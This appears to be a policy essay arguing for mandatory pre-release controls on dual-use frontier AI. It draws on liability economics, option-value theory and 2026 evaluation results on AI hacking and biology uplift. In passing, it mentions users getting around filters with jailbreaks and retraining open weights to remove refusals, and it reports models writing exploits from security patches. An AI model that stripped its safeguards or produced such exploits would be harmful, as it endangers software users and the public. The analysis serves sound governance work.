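# The Legal Case for Mandatory Controls on Dual-Use AI Before Release

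## What are pre-deployment controls, and what do they control?

A pre-deployment control is a legal duty that the developer of an AI model must meet before making the model available. The duty may be as light as notifying a government office by letter that a release is coming, or as heavy as holding the model back until an official has seen test results and approved the release. Governments have long imposed such duties for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. The AI proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models at great expense.

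In the United States, federal oversight of these models is still formally voluntary. Developers may submit a model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and may withdraw at any time, which Sexton (2026) criticizes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that in December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, but that their accord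 is also nonbinding. Several bills in Congress would replace these voluntary arrangements with legal requirements.

### Dual use

A dual-use capability is a model's ability to do something that serves legitimate work but could also help cause serious harm. The standard example is finding flaws in software. A company can run a model over its own code to find flaws and repair them, while a criminal can run the same model over the same code to learn where to break in. Both are asking for the same help until someone writes the patch or the attack. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from this overlap that training a model to refuse whole topics is too crude a response. The June order also addresses both uses. One section sets up a clearinghouse through which government and industry look for software flaws and distribute patches,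 and another directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Biology is the other usual example. A model that can explain how a virus enters a cell, or why a laboratory procedure failed, can help a team develop a vaccine, but it might also let someone with much less training produce a dangerous pathogen. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, cites work from OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organization RAND indicating that the next generation of models might lower the level of training needed. Two years later, Sexton still called the catastrophic outcomes theoretical, but said the capabilities were not, "especially in cyber".

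### How a model reaches its users

A model exists as soon as its training ends. It is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. "Release" can mean several things that a developer does with that file.

The developer's own staff usually use the model before the public has access. Limiting the model to internal use doesn't remove every danger, because somebody may steal the model's weights. Salvador points out that whoever copies the weights is in the same position as someone who trained the model, without having spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

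The developer may next give a limited preview to chosen outsiders. In June 2026, OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations that the federal government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

With hosted access, anyone (or any paying customer) can send questions to the model, which stays on the developer's servers. The developer can watch for misuse, add filters and ban accounts. Users get around these safeguards with techniques called jailbreaks, and Salvador noted in 2024 that many new ones appeared every month in the academic literature alone. But the developer can still shut off access to the model. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, ended worldwide when the model became subject to a government directive in June 2026.

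A developer cannot shut off access to an open-weight model after release, because anyone can copy the published weights and run them on their own machines. They can also alter the model, including by training away its refusals.

A control has to specify which acts it governs. A rule that applied only at public release would do nothing about earlier theft from the laboratory. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks facing AI legislation, Mark and Scher (2025) consider separate gates for training a model, publishing its weights and opening hosted access to it. The bills also differ in which acts they cover. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet*, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before anyone outside got access.

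Lawmakers also need a way to identify which models to control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why governments first used computing power. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even deploying it, so the amount of computation used in training serves as a proxy for danger. The usual threshold became 10²⁶ operations. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models count as "covered", with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber ability. This is closer to what people fear, but it measures only one of the dangers, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would not be covered.

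### A ladder of controls

Pre-deployment controls differ in how much they require of the developer. They differ even more in who bears the burden of proof and in what happens if the regulator does not respond.

| Control | What the developer must do | Who bears the burden of proof | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the government that a model is coming | Nobody; the developer only supplies information | The release goes ahead |
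| Required testing | Run set tests, or let outsiders run them, and hand over the results | The developer, but only to show that the tests took place | The release goes ahead once the results are in |
| Screening with a right to object | File evidence and wait for a fixed period | The regulator, who must find a ground for objecting | The release goes ahead when the period ends |
| Approval | File evidence and wait for a yes | The developer, who must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased |
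| Emergency suspension | Obey an order to stop or restrict the model | The government, which must show a danger of the kind the statute names | The model stays available |

Existing US state laws impose relatively light controls on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centering on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. Belfield describes how a government might introduce stricter controls in stages. First, companies notify officials of large training runs and share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies then take over the testing. Eventually, regulators use the test results to decide whether to authorize deployment at all, which Belfield calls release gate regulation.

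Screening and approval can require the same forms and laboratory results from a developer, but they differ in what happens if the regulator does not act. American drug law has used both. After 1938, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) denied the application within 60 days. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and, more importantly, required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold, a requirement that still applies.

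The default also determines what happens when the regulator is understaffed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release gate would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and Sexton puts that agency's budget at $15 million, compared with the $100 million a year that the memo recommends. The warning is right for a screening rule, under which models are released unexamined if the agency misses its deadlines. Under an approval rule, the same shortage delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. A legislature choosing between the two rules is therefore partly choosing which of these errors it would rather risk.

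A regulator could have options besides approving or rejecting a model. In Belfield's scheme, if the tests don't show that a model is acceptably safe, the regulator can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards around the model or further training. Salvador would start earlier, with the regulator authorizing the training run itself. During training, the regulator and developer would draw up a list of requirements with an experiment for each, so that the developer knew what it had to demonstrate. Approval would then come with conditions on how the developer may deploy the model. The obvious difficulty is time, since an FDA review team takes six to ten months to review a new drug application, while developers release new frontier models every few months.

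The emergency power comes last on the ladder, though it isn't really a stricter form of approval. Officials can use it before or after a release, but they don't have to review a model beforehand. Sexton raises this objection to the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Under the bill, private auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, even during development. But nobody would have to decide before a model's release whether to block it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to suspend it applies to the developer but doesn't affect the copies.

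A country can adopt several levels of control at once. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national regimes, scores approval or filing requirements separately from legally required safeguards. It also covers arrangements for suspension or withdrawal.

### Acting before the harm and acting after it

Lawyers call all rules that apply before any harm occurs *ex ante*. *Ex post* rules let developers release what they like and respond to harm afterward, through damages, fines, prosecution or recall. Most products fall mainly under *ex post* rules, which have several advantages. Nobody has to predict which products will cause harm, courts can see what went wrong and who was careless, and harmless products aren't delayed. Liability can also help prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

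Controls that act only after release are weak when the harm is large or fast. In 1937 an American company shipped a poisonous liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, and they recovered the 234 gallons that remained. By then, Salvador recounts, more than 100 people had died. The recall was thorough, and it had the advantage that inspectors could physically collect the medicine. Damages are also limited, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. When a dual-use model is involved, the person who does the harm is often a stranger to the developer, and a court would have to decide how much of the blame the developer bears.

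The two approaches can work together. A Senate draft of September 2026 combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the backstop that would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations, but also as the hardest part to turn into a workable standard. The dispute is therefore over whether liability and related measures are enough on their own.

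### Two meanings of "legal justification"

Whether the law can justify a control before release depends on whether a legislature has a good enough reason to impose it and whether anyone has lawful authority to do so. The first question depends on facts about harm, testing and cost, and the second on statutes and the Constitution. Mark and Scher separate the two by assuming that restricting the release of dangerous models is in the public interest, and then asking which restrictions the courts would uphold.

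A good reason for controls does not give the government the legal power to impose them. Even if the President became convinced that every frontier model needed a permit, an agency would still need a statute that let it demand one. An essay in Just Security on the June order argues that without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, the administration could not lawfully have set up a permit system, and the courts would have stopped it. Congress could pass such a statute, but its own powers have limits, including free speech protections. An official with clear authority to block a model may also lack a good reason to do so, and may act on thin evidence or out of spite.

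Events in 2026 have blurred the line in practice. Section 3(c) of the June order rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but critics say the country got one anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the loss of public access to Fable and the restricted debut of GPT-5.6 as evidence of a de facto approval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework "voluntary" in name only. Outsiders can't easily check, because the White House finalized the framework in August but had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. If the critics are right, developers face something close to an approval requirement,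 without the published standard or statutory basis that would normally come with it.

### The argument for control before release

The case for a mandatory control combines both meanings. It has six premises, the first five about reasons and the last about authority:

1. Some of the harms that dual-use capabilities could bring about are grave.
2. Some releases cannot be recalled.
3. Remedies that arrive later, such as damages, prosecution and recall, are inadequate to harms of this kind.
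4. A test before release can detect the danger.
5. The cost of waiting for the test, including the good uses that it delays, is acceptable.
6. The law permits the control.

Therefore the law may require a developer to pass the control before releasing the model.

How strongly each premise must hold depends on how strict the control is. A duty to give notice causes almost no delay and requires no test, so the argument for it does not need the fourth premise and barely needs the fifth. An approval requirement needs all six premises to hold fully. The second premise also fits open weights far better than hosted access, so the argument could succeed for open weights and fail for hosted access, unless a hosted model could do irreparable damage before anyone switched it off.

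## Why would irreversible harm justify acting before release?

Two bodies of economic research help decide whether a government should act before a product's release or let courts deal with the harm afterward. In the 1980s Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when the threat of damages is too weak to make companies careful. A decade earlier, economists studying forests and wild land worked out the value of postponing a decision that can't be undone. Some of these economists' assumptions fit AI better than others.

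### Lawsuits or safety rules

A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar prevented more than a dollar of expected harm. But *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that decide whether liability is good enough: whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. The paper concludes that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

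A year earlier, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had put two of these factors into a formula. A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best if the company minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

But suppose that the company's assets are worth y, and that victims sue with probability q. The company will then minimize

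x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is less than 1, or if the harm exceeds the assets, the company takes too little care.

Suppose that a misused model could do $100 billion of harm, and that its developer has $10 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued. The developer would then act as if the disaster would cost $5 billion, a twentieth of the actual harm. It would also take no more care once the potential harm exceeded its assets, so it would take the same precautions against a $10 billion disaster as against a $10 trillion one.

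### The four factors in a catastrophic misuse

The clearest problem with relying on liability is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell points out that even a large firm's potential for harm is often great in relation to its assets. An engineered pandemic could cost more than any AI developer owns. Insurance doesn't necessarily solve this. *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers someone who could cause $100,000 of harm but could pay only $30,000. About 70% of the premium for full coverage would go toward the $70,000 that this person would never have paid, so it can be rational to buy too little insurance, or none. A legislature could instead require developers to hold minimum assets, which *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists among the possible responses, along with criminal liability and safety regulation. But a requirement large enough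 to cover a pandemic would probably put every developer out of business.

Developers might also escape suit. Shavell gives the examples of harms that are hard to trace and harms spread over many people. After a catastrophic misuse, investigators would have to find the culprit and learn which AI model, if any, that person had used. The developer might have logs of the conversations if it hosted the model, but not if the culprit ran open weights. The victims would then have to show that the model's help had made a difference, because a party is liable only for losses that it caused. The textbook correction is to raise damages to offset the chance of escape. If victims sue in only half of all cases, for example, courts should award twice the harm. That works well against a rich polluter, but not against a developer that can't pay for even the original harm.

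Companies usually know more about the risks they pose than regulators do, which favors liability over regulation. Shavell assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how the risks are distributed across companies and has to set one standard for all of them. Companies that pose little danger then spend too much on safety, and the most dangerous ones spend too little. An AI developer likewise knows more than an official does about how it trained a model and what its staff saw in early tests. But Shavell also considers a case in which the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't. A standard can then correct for companies underestimating the danger. Security agencies may have such knowledge about AI, such as which hacking groups are looking for help or where past attempts to make a weapon failed.

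Developers and regulators may both know little about a new AI capability before training ends, or even before release. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, it may be worthwhile for the government to generate information beforehand about how risky each firm is, and to base safety standards on it. In their view, a firm that met the standard should then be free of lawsuits in some situations and face smaller penalties in others. For AI, a test before release could provide much of this information, so the regulator would no longer have to treat harmless and dangerous models alike.

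Administrative cost, the last factor, also appears to favor liability. Courts act only after somebody has suffered harm, whereas regulators also have to check companies that never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) shows that this gives the negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was careless, a built-in advantage in enforcement costs. But when lawsuits do occur, they cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive, according to estimates that Shavell cites. Frontier AI should also be relatively cheap to supervise, because so few companies develop it. The $100 million a year that Sexton recommends for CAISI is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic, although the comparison is less favorable if a pandemic was never likely.

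Negligence law also falls short because courts mostly look at how carefully a company acted, and rarely at how much of the activity it engaged in. A company that took due care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it has too little reason to limit the activity. A developer might follow every accepted precaution in preparing a set of weights for publication when it would have been wiser not to publish them. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, would fix this problem, but the developer would still be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

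Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best. Companies must meet a minimum standard and also pay for any harm they cause. The standard can be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of damages leads the riskier companies to exceed it. If companies have so few assets, or are so unlikely to be sued, that this threat leads none of them to exceed the standard, liability adds nothing and the standard has to be strict enough by itself. The combination probably suits ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot, while the risk of an engineered pandemic probably requires the stricter standard.

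Even so, Shavell's argument doesn't extend to an approval requirement. Shavell treats regulation as a standard of care that companies must meet to engage in an activity. Congress could set such standards for guarding weights or filtering dangerous requests, and punish developers that ignored them, without any official examining a particular model. Holding a model back until someone has examined it makes sense only if waiting has some benefit.

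### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained what that gain could be by considering whether to develop a natural area or preserve it when nobody knows how valuable it will turn out to be. A government that preserves the area this year can still build there next year, when it may know more, but one that builds this year can't get the wild area back. Preservation therefore has an additional value, which economists call option value, because it keeps the choice open until more is known. Anyone weighing an irreversible project should count the loss of that value against it.

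Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average and picks the plan with the best total will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is neutral about risk. Waiting is sometimes better because an average leaves out the chance to choose differently after learning more.

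### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI model would bring 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but it has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it does 150 units of harm, and nobody can recall it. A test takes one period, during which the public goes without the model. For now, assume that the test is perfect.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
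|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no recall possible | 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period for the test, then release only a safe model | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Release now, with a recall after one period that limits the harm to 15 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 15) | 17.5 |

If the model cannot be recalled, waiting for the test is worth 9 units, nearly twice the 5 units from releasing now. A planner who looked only at averages would still release immediately, because 20 units of benefit exceed 15 units of expected harm. If a recall is possible, releasing first is better, because the developer can find out whether the model is dangerous and withdraw it with modest losses if it is. Waiting for the test would then lose almost half of the value.

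Real tests miss things. Suppose that the test clears a share f of dangerous models. Each one that slips through brings 10 units of benefit in the remaining period and 150 of harm, a net loss of 140. Waiting is then worth

9 + 0.1 × f × (10 − 150) = 9 − 14f

This is more than 5 only if f, the share of dangerous models the test misses, is below about 0.29. If the test misses three in ten, it is better to release the model untested, even though the harm is irreversible.

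This agrees with a general rule that Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived for business investment. A firm should make an irreversible investment only when it would lose more by deferring than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, deferring loses the first period's 10 units of benefit. A perfect test is worth 14, because one time in ten it prevents a net loss of 140. A test that misses three in ten harmful cases is worth only 9.8, slightly less than the 10 lost by waiting.

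False alarms also reduce the value of a test. If the test catches every dangerous model but also rejects a share g of the safe ones, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − g), and immediate release is better once g exceeds about 0.44. The case for waiting therefore depends on both irreversible harm and an informative test. With a useless test, a compulsory delay would deprive the public of the model's benefits for a time without providing any information about its safety.

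The case for waiting also depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing. With a perfect test and the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better than immediate release only when that probability is above about 0.07. For a model with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, releasing now is worth 18.5 and waiting is worth 9.9. A rule that made every developer wait would therefore do more harm than good if most of the models it covered were like this one. The argument supports controls on models that officials have a particular reason to worry about, so it could fail if the method for identifying those models is poor.

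The example assumes that waiting brings new information. People can learn more about a forest's value over time whether or not anyone builds a road through it. But some facts about an AI model may emerge only when large numbers of people use it, including people trying to misuse it. If testers can't imitate these users well, f will be high, and another month of laboratory testing won't lower it much. Letting selected outsiders use the model early may reveal more, but it carries some risk.

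A preview also makes the choice less stark than in the example. Option value matters most clearly when a decision is all or nothing, and economists have debated how far the result extends to decisions about how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than most economists recognize, particularly if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker keeps more flexibility. But the result can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Publishing a model's weights is close to all or nothing, whereas a developer can open hosted access to a hundred users, then to a million, and learn something at each step.

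### Irreversible, catastrophic, or both

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought option value into the law of risk. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two principles that people often confuse. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should pay for precautions that preserve the option to prevent it later. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

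Irreversibility is a weak reason to act before release unless the harm is also large. Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Every traffic death is permanent, but no country requires approval for each car journey. In the worked example, if nobody could recall the model but a dangerous one would do only 15 units of harm in total, immediate release would be worth 18.5, twice as much as waiting. A model that wrote slightly better spam might fit this description, because its developer could never take back the published weights but the harm would be small.

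Sunstein gives two useful meanings of "irreversible." One concerns option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The other concerns losses that nothing else can properly replace, because what is lost is different in kind or even unique. The extinction of a species is an obvious example, and the deaths in a pandemic may be another, since no payment to the survivors makes up for them. This second meaning supports precaution even where nobody expects to learn much by waiting, but it doesn't establish how much precaution is justified.

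A release that can be reversed can also cause catastrophic harm. Suppose the developer in the example could withdraw the model after one period, but a dangerous model would have done its 150 units of harm by then. Immediate release would be worth only 4, and waiting would still be worth 9. Being able to withdraw a model helps only to the extent that it prevents harm. If someone used a hosted model to shut down the computers of many hospitals, the developer could cut off access within the hour and engineers could restore the computers within a week, but patients might have died before then.

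The case for acting before release is strongest when a harm is both irreversible and catastrophic, but an expected-value calculation gives catastrophes no special treatment. If the harm were 15,000 units and its probability one in a thousand, releasing the model immediately would still be worth 5, and waiting would be worth just under 10, much the same as before. The most plausible reason for *special* precautions is that the probability is unknown. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate whether it is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. With this much harm at stake, that difference determines whether to wait, because waiting is better only if the probability is higher than about one in 1,500.

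Skeptics can fairly object that, because of this sensitivity, anyone free to pick the worst case can pick one terrible enough to justify any delay. At 1.5 million units of harm, a chance of one in 150,000 is already enough. A legislature therefore needs evidence that such a capability exists or is close, not just a description of its possible consequences. Courts have their own standards for how strong that evidence must be. The benefits lost to delay may also be irrecoverable, and Sunstein objects to broad versions of the precautionary principle for this reason. Taken literally, they would forbid both waiting and releasing.

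## Can a released AI capability be taken back?

A developer that holds the only copy of a model can switch it off, but can't make users forget what they learned from it or undo what they did with it. How much a developer can take back depends partly on how it released the model and partly on what people have already used the model for.

### Open weights

Developers can't recall model weights once they have published them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of a model that the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent. BitTorrent is a file-sharing network designed so that no single party can control it. Websites that host models can take them down, but this doesn't stop anyone who has already saved a copy. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio,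 Clare and colleagues (2026) consider such takedowns a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers.

Giving a model's weights only to approved users isn't much safer than releasing them openly. Meta tried this with LLaMA 1 in 2023, and copies soon spread online. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the episode to show how hard such limits are to enforce.

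The developer of an open-weight model also can't make users install a corrected version. Users can train away the original's refusals, but knowledge it never learned seems harder to restore. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering harmful material out of the training data can make a model ten times more resistant to tampering than defenses added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss open models in 2025, it reported that even versions deliberately retrained for harmful purposes stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is the right kind of test for open weights because it covers what other people could turn the model into.

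Published weights can also become more dangerous as training methods improve. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. According to the model card *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, and all the gains came from further training. Yet GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software flaws. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights and enough money and skill could have attempted something similar, so a regulator that tested GLM-5.2 only as published would have underestimated the risk.

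### Hosted access

Developers can withdraw hosted models quickly. Anthropic shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within hours of the government directive of June 2026 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

A developer can recall a hosted release only while nobody else has the weights, so recall depends on the developer's security. A thief would have a permanent copy of a model that is probably more capable than any open one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They also expect that securing the hardware supply chain would take years.

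Competitors can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. If the researchers are right, withdrawing the two American models would stop Z.ai from collecting more answers but would not affect GLM-5.2.

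Ordinary users also keep what they have learned from a model. They can save a list of software flaws or a set of laboratory instructions in a text file, and it remains just as useful after the model that wrote it has gone offline.

### Harms that people can and can't repair

Suppose a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a web browser and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The browser's maker can fix the flaw, and the exploit then stops working on every computer that installs the update, though earlier victims still bear their losses.

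A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In June 2026 Anthropic described testing whether its Mythos Preview model could work backward from security patches to exploits. The model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and from 21 Windows patches it produced 8 exploits that gave an attacker full control of the system. The flaws became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model's first demonstration of an attack on Windows took 31 minutes, and the slowest of the full exploits took about 5.7 hours. Companies often take much longer to install a patch, because they have to schedule downtime and check that the patch won't crash their systems.

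Real attackers are also fast. Digital Today cites a Google report that attackers exploited two recent flaws, one about 20 hours after disclosure and the other less than 10 hours after. Digital Today doesn't report that AI was involved in either attack.

A published method for making a dangerous virus is hard to neutralize. Governments can make the method more difficult to use, for example by having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, and scientists can develop vaccines, but both take time. A pathogen that is already spreading is even harder to neutralize, because catching whoever released it doesn't stop the spread.

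Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to control AI capabilities in biology than in hacking, but the evidence that current models have dangerous capabilities is stronger for hacking.

### The evidence on hacking

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In one, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best closed models managed to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

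The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result suggests a danger to small, poorly protected businesses more than to banks. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks.

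Z.ai announced on August 14 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because it was worried about the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the safety evaluations the company ran with vetted security partners during that time. Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. In October, the research group Epoch AI used the model, which anyone could now download, to turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

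### The evidence on biology

The leading American developers began taking special precautions in 2025 because they couldn't rule out a biological danger. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without definitive evidence that it had crossed the relevant threshold, and that OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's o3 model had by then outperformed 94% of experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

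Computer-based tests also show that AI models help novices a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. AI raised overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it.

Laboratory work has turned out differently. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6%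 of the internet group. This is a difference of about one person, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did better at 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work, which Active Site calls a positive trend.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into capable virologists. It is weaker evidence about a determined person with more than eight weeks, or about the models of late 2026. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that the need for hands-on skill will stop novices. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that one motivated amateur could learn difficult chemistry, but it doesn't show that an amateur could make a virus,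 or how much AI would help.

### How far open models lag behind

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI ran 70 short hacking tasks as well as simulated network attacks, and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Approximate lag |
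|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models of January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The trend in the gap between open and closed models is less certain than the range of its estimated size. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the gap widened over time on CAISI's general measure, whereas AISI found that it narrowed for hacking. A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved sharply. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and Kimi K3's score of zero out of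 41 shows how large that jump was.

None of these estimates covers biology specifically. But GLM-5.2 roughly matches the general ability of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released months after it had begun applying its biological precautions. Open models may therefore already have the abilities that led closed developers to add safeguards, and developers can't enforce those safeguards after an open release.

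### The marginal-risk objection

Critics of restrictions argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. An open model that repeats what is in a library book adds very little, even if the subject is alarming. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone assessing a release first identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defenses. The assessor would then ask what risk the model adds, how easily society could defend against it, and which assumptions the answer depends on. The researchers found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had left part of this analysis incomplete.

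"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in February 2024, judged the marginal risk from open models that find software flaws to be low. It said there was no known evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way, and that defenders could use the same tools. But it explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

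NTIA was similarly cautious that July. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions forever, so it advised the government to monitor the risks and keep the option to restrict some models later. It suggested tracking the lag between closed and open models, as AISI and CAISI now do. It also acknowledged that, under this approach, proof of a danger might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model.

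The evidence from 2026 undermines the 2024 conclusion about hacking. An open model can now write working exploits before users receive the fix, so the assumption about the balance between attack and defense looks doubtful. The 2024 method, measuring marginal risk, is still right, but the result depends on what is already available. Blocking a new American open model that was only as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would achieve almost nothing, because attackers already have GLM-5.3. Publishing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add a great deal of risk.

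Bengio and colleagues point out that measuring each release only against the previous one also has a problem, because small increases in risk add up. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5%, each might look acceptable, but the total risk would be 63% higher than before the first.

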